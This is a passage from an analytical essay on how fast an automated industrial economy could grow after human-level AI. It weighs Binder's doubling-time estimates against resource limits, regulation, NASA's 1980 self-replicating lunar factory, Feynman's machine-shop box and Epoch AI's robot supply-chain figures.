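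Advanced chips are the obvious example. A reader suggested that chip production might hold everything back. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital, and that the economy could make up for long delivery times by building more chip factories. Binder also doubted that chips would limit the transition from today's economy, but had not investigated this in detail and accepted that the tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. The reply is convincing for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. A shortage is much more likely during the first few doublings, when many industries need chips at once and new chip factories are still under construction.

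### What if some jobs resist automation?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" would restrain growth. If production needs many different tasks, the slowest-improving ones hold back output, however good machines become at the rest. They find that the productivity of capital has risen at least 5 percentage points a year faster than other sources of productivity combined. On this account, automation has helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, so any task that people still have to do would be a weak link.

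Binder replies that workers displaced by machines could move to those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that the displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks and that each task needs a similar amount of labour. A 20-fold expansion is a little over four doublings, so if production doubled every year, a shortage of workers would stop growth after four or five years unless somebody automated the remaining tasks first.

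Binder thinks somebody would probably automate a task that held back the whole economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model raise productivity across all tasks, but in reality researchers would concentrate on such a task because automating it would be so valuable.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti study the whole economy, including services that people may always prefer to get from other people. Binder counts physical output, and making steel and power stations doesn't depend on automating services such as babysitting or singing. Steel production could therefore double every year while GDP, which gives services a large weight, grows much more slowly. For physical output, the tasks that resist automation would matter mainly if they were inside the production chain, such as repairing a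 chip-making machine or dealing with a fault nobody has seen before.

### Is there enough metal and fuel?

Mining is a small industry, so even much more expensive metals would barely slow growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate in Part 1 would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer copper ore, which takes more capital per ton of metal. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy means mining about as much again. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain 0.37 percent copper, and a ton of metal would take 1.4 times as much mining capital as it does now. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15 percent copper, and a ton of metal would take 3.3 times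 as much capital. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before that, manufacturers could switch many wires and motors to aluminum, as the NASA team did with the LMF's wires.

Oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building a second economy's worth of capital by present methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them. An economy five times today's size could not be built on oil with current technology. Natural gas could last until the economy had grown eight- to tenfold. There is far more coal, but burning it would do enormous damage to the climate. So the electric growth rates, with their longer doubling times, are the better guide to growth beyond the first doubling or two.

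Most of Binder's resource estimates stop at ten times the present economy, or a little over three doublings. They show that a shortage of resources need not prevent the first few doublings. An economy that doubled every year for a decade would be about 1,000 times as large as today's, and the estimates don't show whether the Earth could supply it. Binder expects new technology to have changed production completely by then.

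### From a possible rate to a likely one

Regulation could slow or prevent growth. American factories already followed safety and environmental rules in 2017, so the tables include some of the cost of compliance. Slow permits, like longer construction times, would lengthen the doubling time but leave it well below a decade. *Forethought's How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, presents roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

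A ban, by contrast, could stop growth completely. Binder argues that bans would not last. If one American state outlawed the robots, the factories would move to another, and if one country did, its rivals would soon have a much larger industrial base. This argument is persuasive for a single state or country acting alone, but less so for a group of countries that control the supply of essential equipment. Binder finds that machine tools would be scarce at first, so refusing to export them could hold back a country that had few of its own.

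Competition also affects how much people reinvest. In an example from Part 1, two countries start equal, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. One does, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A government that feared its rival might accept lower consumption to keep up. But the example shows only what a country would gain by reinvesting everything, not whether it would do so. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces.

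Grilo (2026), in a post that shares the interview and its title, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because a von Neumann growth rate is a maximum for a given set of production methods, and reaching it requires full automation, heavy reinvestment and an economy reorganized around making machines. Binder makes a similar distinction in Part 1, arguing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. Binder writes that this prediction may be right, but that it is about technology rather than economics.

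Investment offers some evidence of what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They estimate how large a productivity boom would be needed to justify this spending. But much of the money is going into data centres, which make up only about half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Similar spending on machine-tool factories, steelworks and power stations would be much stronger evidence that investors expect industry to double every year.

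## What do the old studies imply for the lag after human-level AI?

Binder's growth rates apply once machines can do all the work in an economy. The lag before that starts when AI can do people's thinking at a competitive cost, and ends when automated industry that makes its own machines is as large as the industry people run today. The engineers of 1980 planned a factory for much the same situation, since they assumed the intelligence and designed the machinery. But they left out much of the lag, and their best-known figure, the one-year copying time, is little help in estimating it.

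### Do recent forecasts use the old studies?

Recent estimates of industrial growth after full automation apparently don't draw on the early factory studies. Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares its result with earlier estimates that also assume full automation, including one by the economist Robin Hanson from 2001. All of these come from economic models or statistics rather than factory designs. Binder's later essay credits von Neumann's growth calculation and the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables in the 1930s, but mentions neither the NASA study nor Freitas and Merkle's survey. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for Forethought also relies on economic statistics.

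So the forecasters did not borrow NASA's one-year figure, but that figure doesn't confirm theirs either, because the 1980 team chose it before sizing the machines.

The recent estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar also share a method: both compare what American industry produces with the value of its capital. If statisticians undervalue old machinery, both doubling times are too short.

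In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman offers a more useful check. He takes the cost of an ordinary machine shop's equipment, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages. He estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build a second shop, and a professional machinist thought this was about right.

Feynman then proposes a smaller version, a metal box one metre across that contains robot arms and machine tools a fifth of the normal size. If the tools move at the usual speed, they finish parts a fifth of the size in a fifth of the time. Working around the clock makes the box another four times faster, but Feynman doubles the time because robots are clumsier than people. Together, these changes cut the copying time from a year to about five weeks.

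Feynman at least calculated the one-year estimate, but for an easier job than NASA's, because the shop buys its steel, castings and electronics. The estimate could also be too short, because it uses the prices of machines made in specialized factories, and a small shop would lack some of those factories' equipment. The shop has its own motor winder and ball-bearing grinder, but Feynman accepts that other important labour-saving machines may be missing.

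### Developing machines that can copy themselves

The lag has three parts. Engineers have to develop a set of machines that can make and maintain one another, somebody has to build and start the first set, and the machines then have to multiply until there are enough to matter. The old studies are least informative about how long development would take.

*Feasibility*, a section of the NASA study's final report, counts a design as credible if its technology is at least "conceivable" within two decades of dedicated research. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team used this rule to choose designs, and left it to future contractors to extrapolate progress in automation and space manufacturing, predict when the factory would become feasible, and estimate its cost and schedule. The team warned that inventions are "notoriously hard to schedule in advance".

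Frosch's estimate of a decade and the team's 20-year programme both included work on machine intelligence, so adding either figure to the arrival date of human-level AI would count that work twice. Neither source shows how much work would remain once the intelligence existed.

Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that existing automation technology made it feasible to design a self-replicating lunar factory, which is a weaker claim than that anyone could build one. The NASA team could have avoided the problem of machine intelligence by planning for human operators, but it concentrated on full autonomy, partly because that was the harder technical challenge. Freitas and Merkle point out that an early factory could receive instructions from outside and gradually take over its own control.

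If intelligence were the only thing missing, people could have operated such a factory by remote control decades ago. One reader of Feynman's essay believes they could have, as long as the factory imported its electronics, but thinks it would never have been competitive. Human-level AI would remove the main obstacle almost immediately if that obstacle was wages, but if nobody knew how to design a small set of machines with high enough closure, AI would still have to solve that problem. History doesn't show which obstacle mattered more, because hardly anyone paid for a serious attempt, and ordinary factories were already making machines more cheaply.

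AI would speed up the design work. The NASA team thought a full closure analysis of even a very simple system would take tens of thousands of hours. A thousand AI workers could do 50,000 hours of work in about two days, if they could divide it up.

Physical tests would be harder to speed up. The Fertility Test requires a machine's copy to make another copy, so a factory with a one-year replication time needs at least two years to pass. If two designs failed at the end of the test and the third passed, testing alone would take six years. Engineers could save time by testing each machine separately, or by starting with something small like Feynman's box, which could pass in ten weeks. Wear would still take longer to show up, since a bearing that fails after five years will pass a two-year test.

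Another reader of the essay described a former employer that had tried for more than a decade to automate its machining completely. The machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but some needed frequent attention. The reader blamed the lack of an AI that could use a robot arm for a machinist's odd jobs, such as changing cutting inserts and clearing tangles of metal shavings. Human-level AI might well do these jobs, but the example shows that a company can spend a long time on the last few tasks after automating most of the work.

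Binder's calculation starts only after this stage, but Binder argues in the essay that robot hardware would not cause much delay. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that robots can do skilled work under intelligent control, but weaker evidence that they could keep a whole supply chain running, which would also require them to repair one another and deal with unexpected faults.

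### Building the first factory

The NASA team allowed one working year, or two calendar years, to set up its seed, not counting the time to build it on Earth and launch it. The growth table includes no delays after setup.

A factory on Earth needs a building, production lines and people or robots to run them, though it doesn't need a floor of melted lunar soil. In its April 2026 report on robot production, Epoch AI estimates that building a new factory in China takes six to nine months if money is not a constraint. In the United States, converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months, much less time than building a new factory usually takes. These times all assume human builders and managers.

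A delay of this kind matters more if every new factory has to go through it. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026) shows why with a simple model. Suppose each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year, and each new machine waits τ years before it starts work. The machines that start work today come from the smaller stock of τ years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

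If a is 1, so that the machines make their own weight in a year, the stock doubles in about 8 months with no delay, 12 months with a six-month delay, and about 20 months with a two-year delay. These examples exaggerate the effect of slow construction, because machines can often go into existing buildings and materials arrive throughout a project.

The same post argues that AI could remove the time spent on permits and match the fastest construction anyone has achieved. Some delays would remain, such as the time concrete needs to harden and the time chip factories need to reduce the number of defective chips.

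### Why the starting size matters

The LMF's growth also takes a long time because its seed is tiny. Suppose a useful size is a billion tons of machinery, roughly half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year. A 100-ton seed has to grow ten-million-fold to reach that size, which takes a little over 23 doublings. The following table shows how much a larger seed would help.

| Starting mass | Doublings to a billion tons | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years |
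|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 23.3 | 23 | 47 |
| 10,000 tons | 16.6 | 17 | 33 |
| 1 million tons | 10.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 million tons | 3.3 | 3 | 7 |

If all the factories cooperated, the NASA team's formula would give about 17 working years for the 100-ton seed, or 33 calendar years.

On Earth, an automated sector could start with far more than 100 tons of machinery. The world makes roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year, which together weigh more than 100 million tons. Machine tools and power stations are harder to make than cars, but existing industry could clearly supply much more machinery than a rocket could carry, and keep supplying more each year.

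A simple model shows the effect of that continuing supply. Let K(t) be the automated sector's capital after t years, g its growth rate when it reinvests everything, and I the capital that the rest of the economy adds each year. Then:

dK/dt = gK + I

Capital added at time s has grown by a factor of e^(g(t−s)) by time t. If the sector starts with nothing, adding up all the contributions from time 0 to time t gives:

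K(t) = (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose the rest of the economy invests an amount equal to 2 percent of the existing capital stock in the automated sector each year. If the sector grows at rate g on its own, it matches the existing stock after t years, where e^(gt) = 1 + g/0.02. This takes about 5 years if the sector on its own doubles every year (g = 0.69), and about 8 if it doubles every two years (g = 0.35). Without self-replication, the same investment would take 50 years.

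In the one-year case, the old economy supplies about a tenth of the machines, and the automated sector makes the rest. The steady investment has nearly the same effect as starting with a seed of size I/g, which here is about 3 percent of existing capital. From there the sector needs about 5 doublings, compared with 23 for a 100-ton seed growing to a billion tons.

Two percent of the $34 trillion of American capital in Binder's tables would be $680 billion a year. That is a lot, but somewhat less than the five largest American technology companies were expected to spend on capital in 2026. If investment were a tenth of that two percent, the sector would take about 8 years to match existing capital when doubling every year, and 15 when doubling every two years.

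The model treats all capital as interchangeable, but an investor may not find $680 billion worth of machine tools for sale. Binder's industry-by-industry calculation of the transition accounts for such shortages.

### What changes between the Moon and the Earth?

The NASA team had particular reasons for wanting a factory without people. *Replicating Systems Concepts*, the final report's chapter on the factory, begins by arguing that fuel and good ores were becoming scarcer on Earth and that the Moon had plenty of minerals. Human workers there would be expensive and in danger, so the factory had to be as automated as possible.

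On Earth, by contrast, human workers can make or do whatever the machines can't, so a factory needs much less closure at the beginning. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Human workers could easily staff the first robot factories, and robots could then replace them one job at a time. Feynman, whose box follows the older approach of designing a complete small system, acknowledged in the discussion of the essay that this gradual route "may well be the one that succeeds".

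Materials are also easier to obtain on Earth. Copper ore today contains about 0.5 percent copper, around 350 times as much as the soil of the lunar maria. Water and air supply the hydrogen and nitrogen that would have been hard for the LMF to collect, and a factory on Earth can buy plastics, lubricants and furnace linings. It can also use the electricity grid at night. The Moon's natural vacuum helps with processes such as the LMF's vapour deposition, but that is a small advantage by comparison.

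The Replicating Systems Concepts Team nevertheless thought that self-replicating factories would be less practical on Earth, and possibly undesirable, because of their social and ecological effects. It observed that Earth's industrial societies were already huge replicating systems made of people and machines. A new automated sector would have to compete with them for land, power and metals, whereas the team's proposed lunar factory would have had no competition for lunar soil. This competition might slow the sector's growth, but the sector could also buy almost everything it needed from those societies.

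### When suppliers limit growth

Closure still matters for an automated factory on Earth, even though it can buy the "vitamin" parts it can't make itself. Once it has used up its suppliers' spare capacity, it can double only as fast as they do.

Feynman's plan, which reaches a billion boxes in three years, is an extreme example. Each box needs about a kilogram of parts that it can't make, including all its electronics, so its closure is about 98 percent by mass if it also has a source of steel. The number of boxes rises from half a billion to a billion in the last five weeks, so suppliers would have to deliver 500 million kits of parts in that time, at roughly four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones.

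Epoch AI used a similar comparison to estimate a limit of roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year. It counted the main components in a fairly simple humanoid and compared them with world production. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type of gearbox for joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids, even if nobody else buys any reducers.

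More reducers would not solve the whole problem, because other parts would soon run short. The last column of this table shows how much supply would have to increase to make 10 million humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Increase needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
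| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.2 times |

Some of these limits are probably too low, because public data on production is scarce. But robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

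How long the shortage would last depends on how fast suppliers could expand. Under current plans, Epoch AI expects reducer output to double by 2028 and again by 2030, or once every two years. If demand surged, it considers a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 plausible, which would mean three to five doublings in less than five years, or one every 11 to 17 months. Reducers must be precise to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms and nanometre precision of chip-making, so an automated machine-tool industry could presumably learn to make them fairly early.

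Epoch AI's average doubling time of about three years for robot production is a poor guide to how fast this could happen. It matches the simple average of five doubling times that range from six months for humanoids to about eight years for robot arms. The humanoid figure comes from a base of only about 16,000 robots in 2025, most of which companies bought for research or marketing. The robot-arm figure reflects demand for machines that can do only a limited range of jobs.

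To estimate the effect of a surge in demand, the researchers looked at wartime production and other sudden shocks. In the most comparable cases, annual growth factors rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would shorten the doubling time for established types of robot to 10 to 16 months. This is close to the doubling times in the recent forecasts, and it doesn't depend on robots building robots, which Epoch AI mostly left out. But the industries in these cases drew on the rest of the economy, so their growth shows how fast one industry can expand, not how fast all industries can expand at once.

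### Reasons to expect a short lag, and a long one

The old studies suggest a short lag if intelligence was the main thing missing. The NASA team's rough design, based on 1980 technology, had mass and energy needs compatible with a one-year copying time. The team considered the necessary machine intelligence beyond the state of the art, but human-level AI would supply it. Feynman also thinks that the lack of AI control had kept people from building a self-reproducing machine.

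Recent work also supports the designers' preference for simple methods. According to Part 3, the growth rate that American industry could have reached with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machinery. If robot labour were cheap, factories using older methods that need less machinery could therefore multiply faster. The LMF, with its four ways of making parts, and the crude first machines of Metzger's bootstrapping plan both follow this approach. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, which allows for better use of existing and older methods.

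The same studies suggest a long lag if closure was the main obstacle. The NASA team never had the complete parts list needed to show that its factory could copy itself. Later designers who counted parts more carefully tended to accept more imports, as Borgue and Hein did for their small probe. Laboratory robots can copy themselves only from finished modules, so most of NASA's proposed development programme remains undone after more than 45 years. New industries can be slow to build even when the technology is known and money is plentiful. Epoch AI notes that the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War.

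Most of this evidence for a long lag concerns small factories that have to be self-sufficient. It gives strong reason to doubt that 100 tons of machinery could copy itself soon after human-level AI arrives, but much weaker reason to doubt that robots could take over the work in existing factories, which together already make nearly everything they need. For existing factories, the main uncertainty is how long robots would take to learn the last jobs that people do, particularly maintenance and repair.

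Development time could matter more than doubling time. In the investment example, suppose development takes two years after human-level AI arrives and building the first factories takes another year. The automated sector would then match existing industry about 8 years after human-level AI if it doubled every year, or 11 if it doubled every two years. If development took ten years instead, it would take about 16 or 19 years. Halving the doubling time therefore saves three years, while shortening development from ten years to two saves eight. None of the old studies estimated how long development would take once human-level AI was available.
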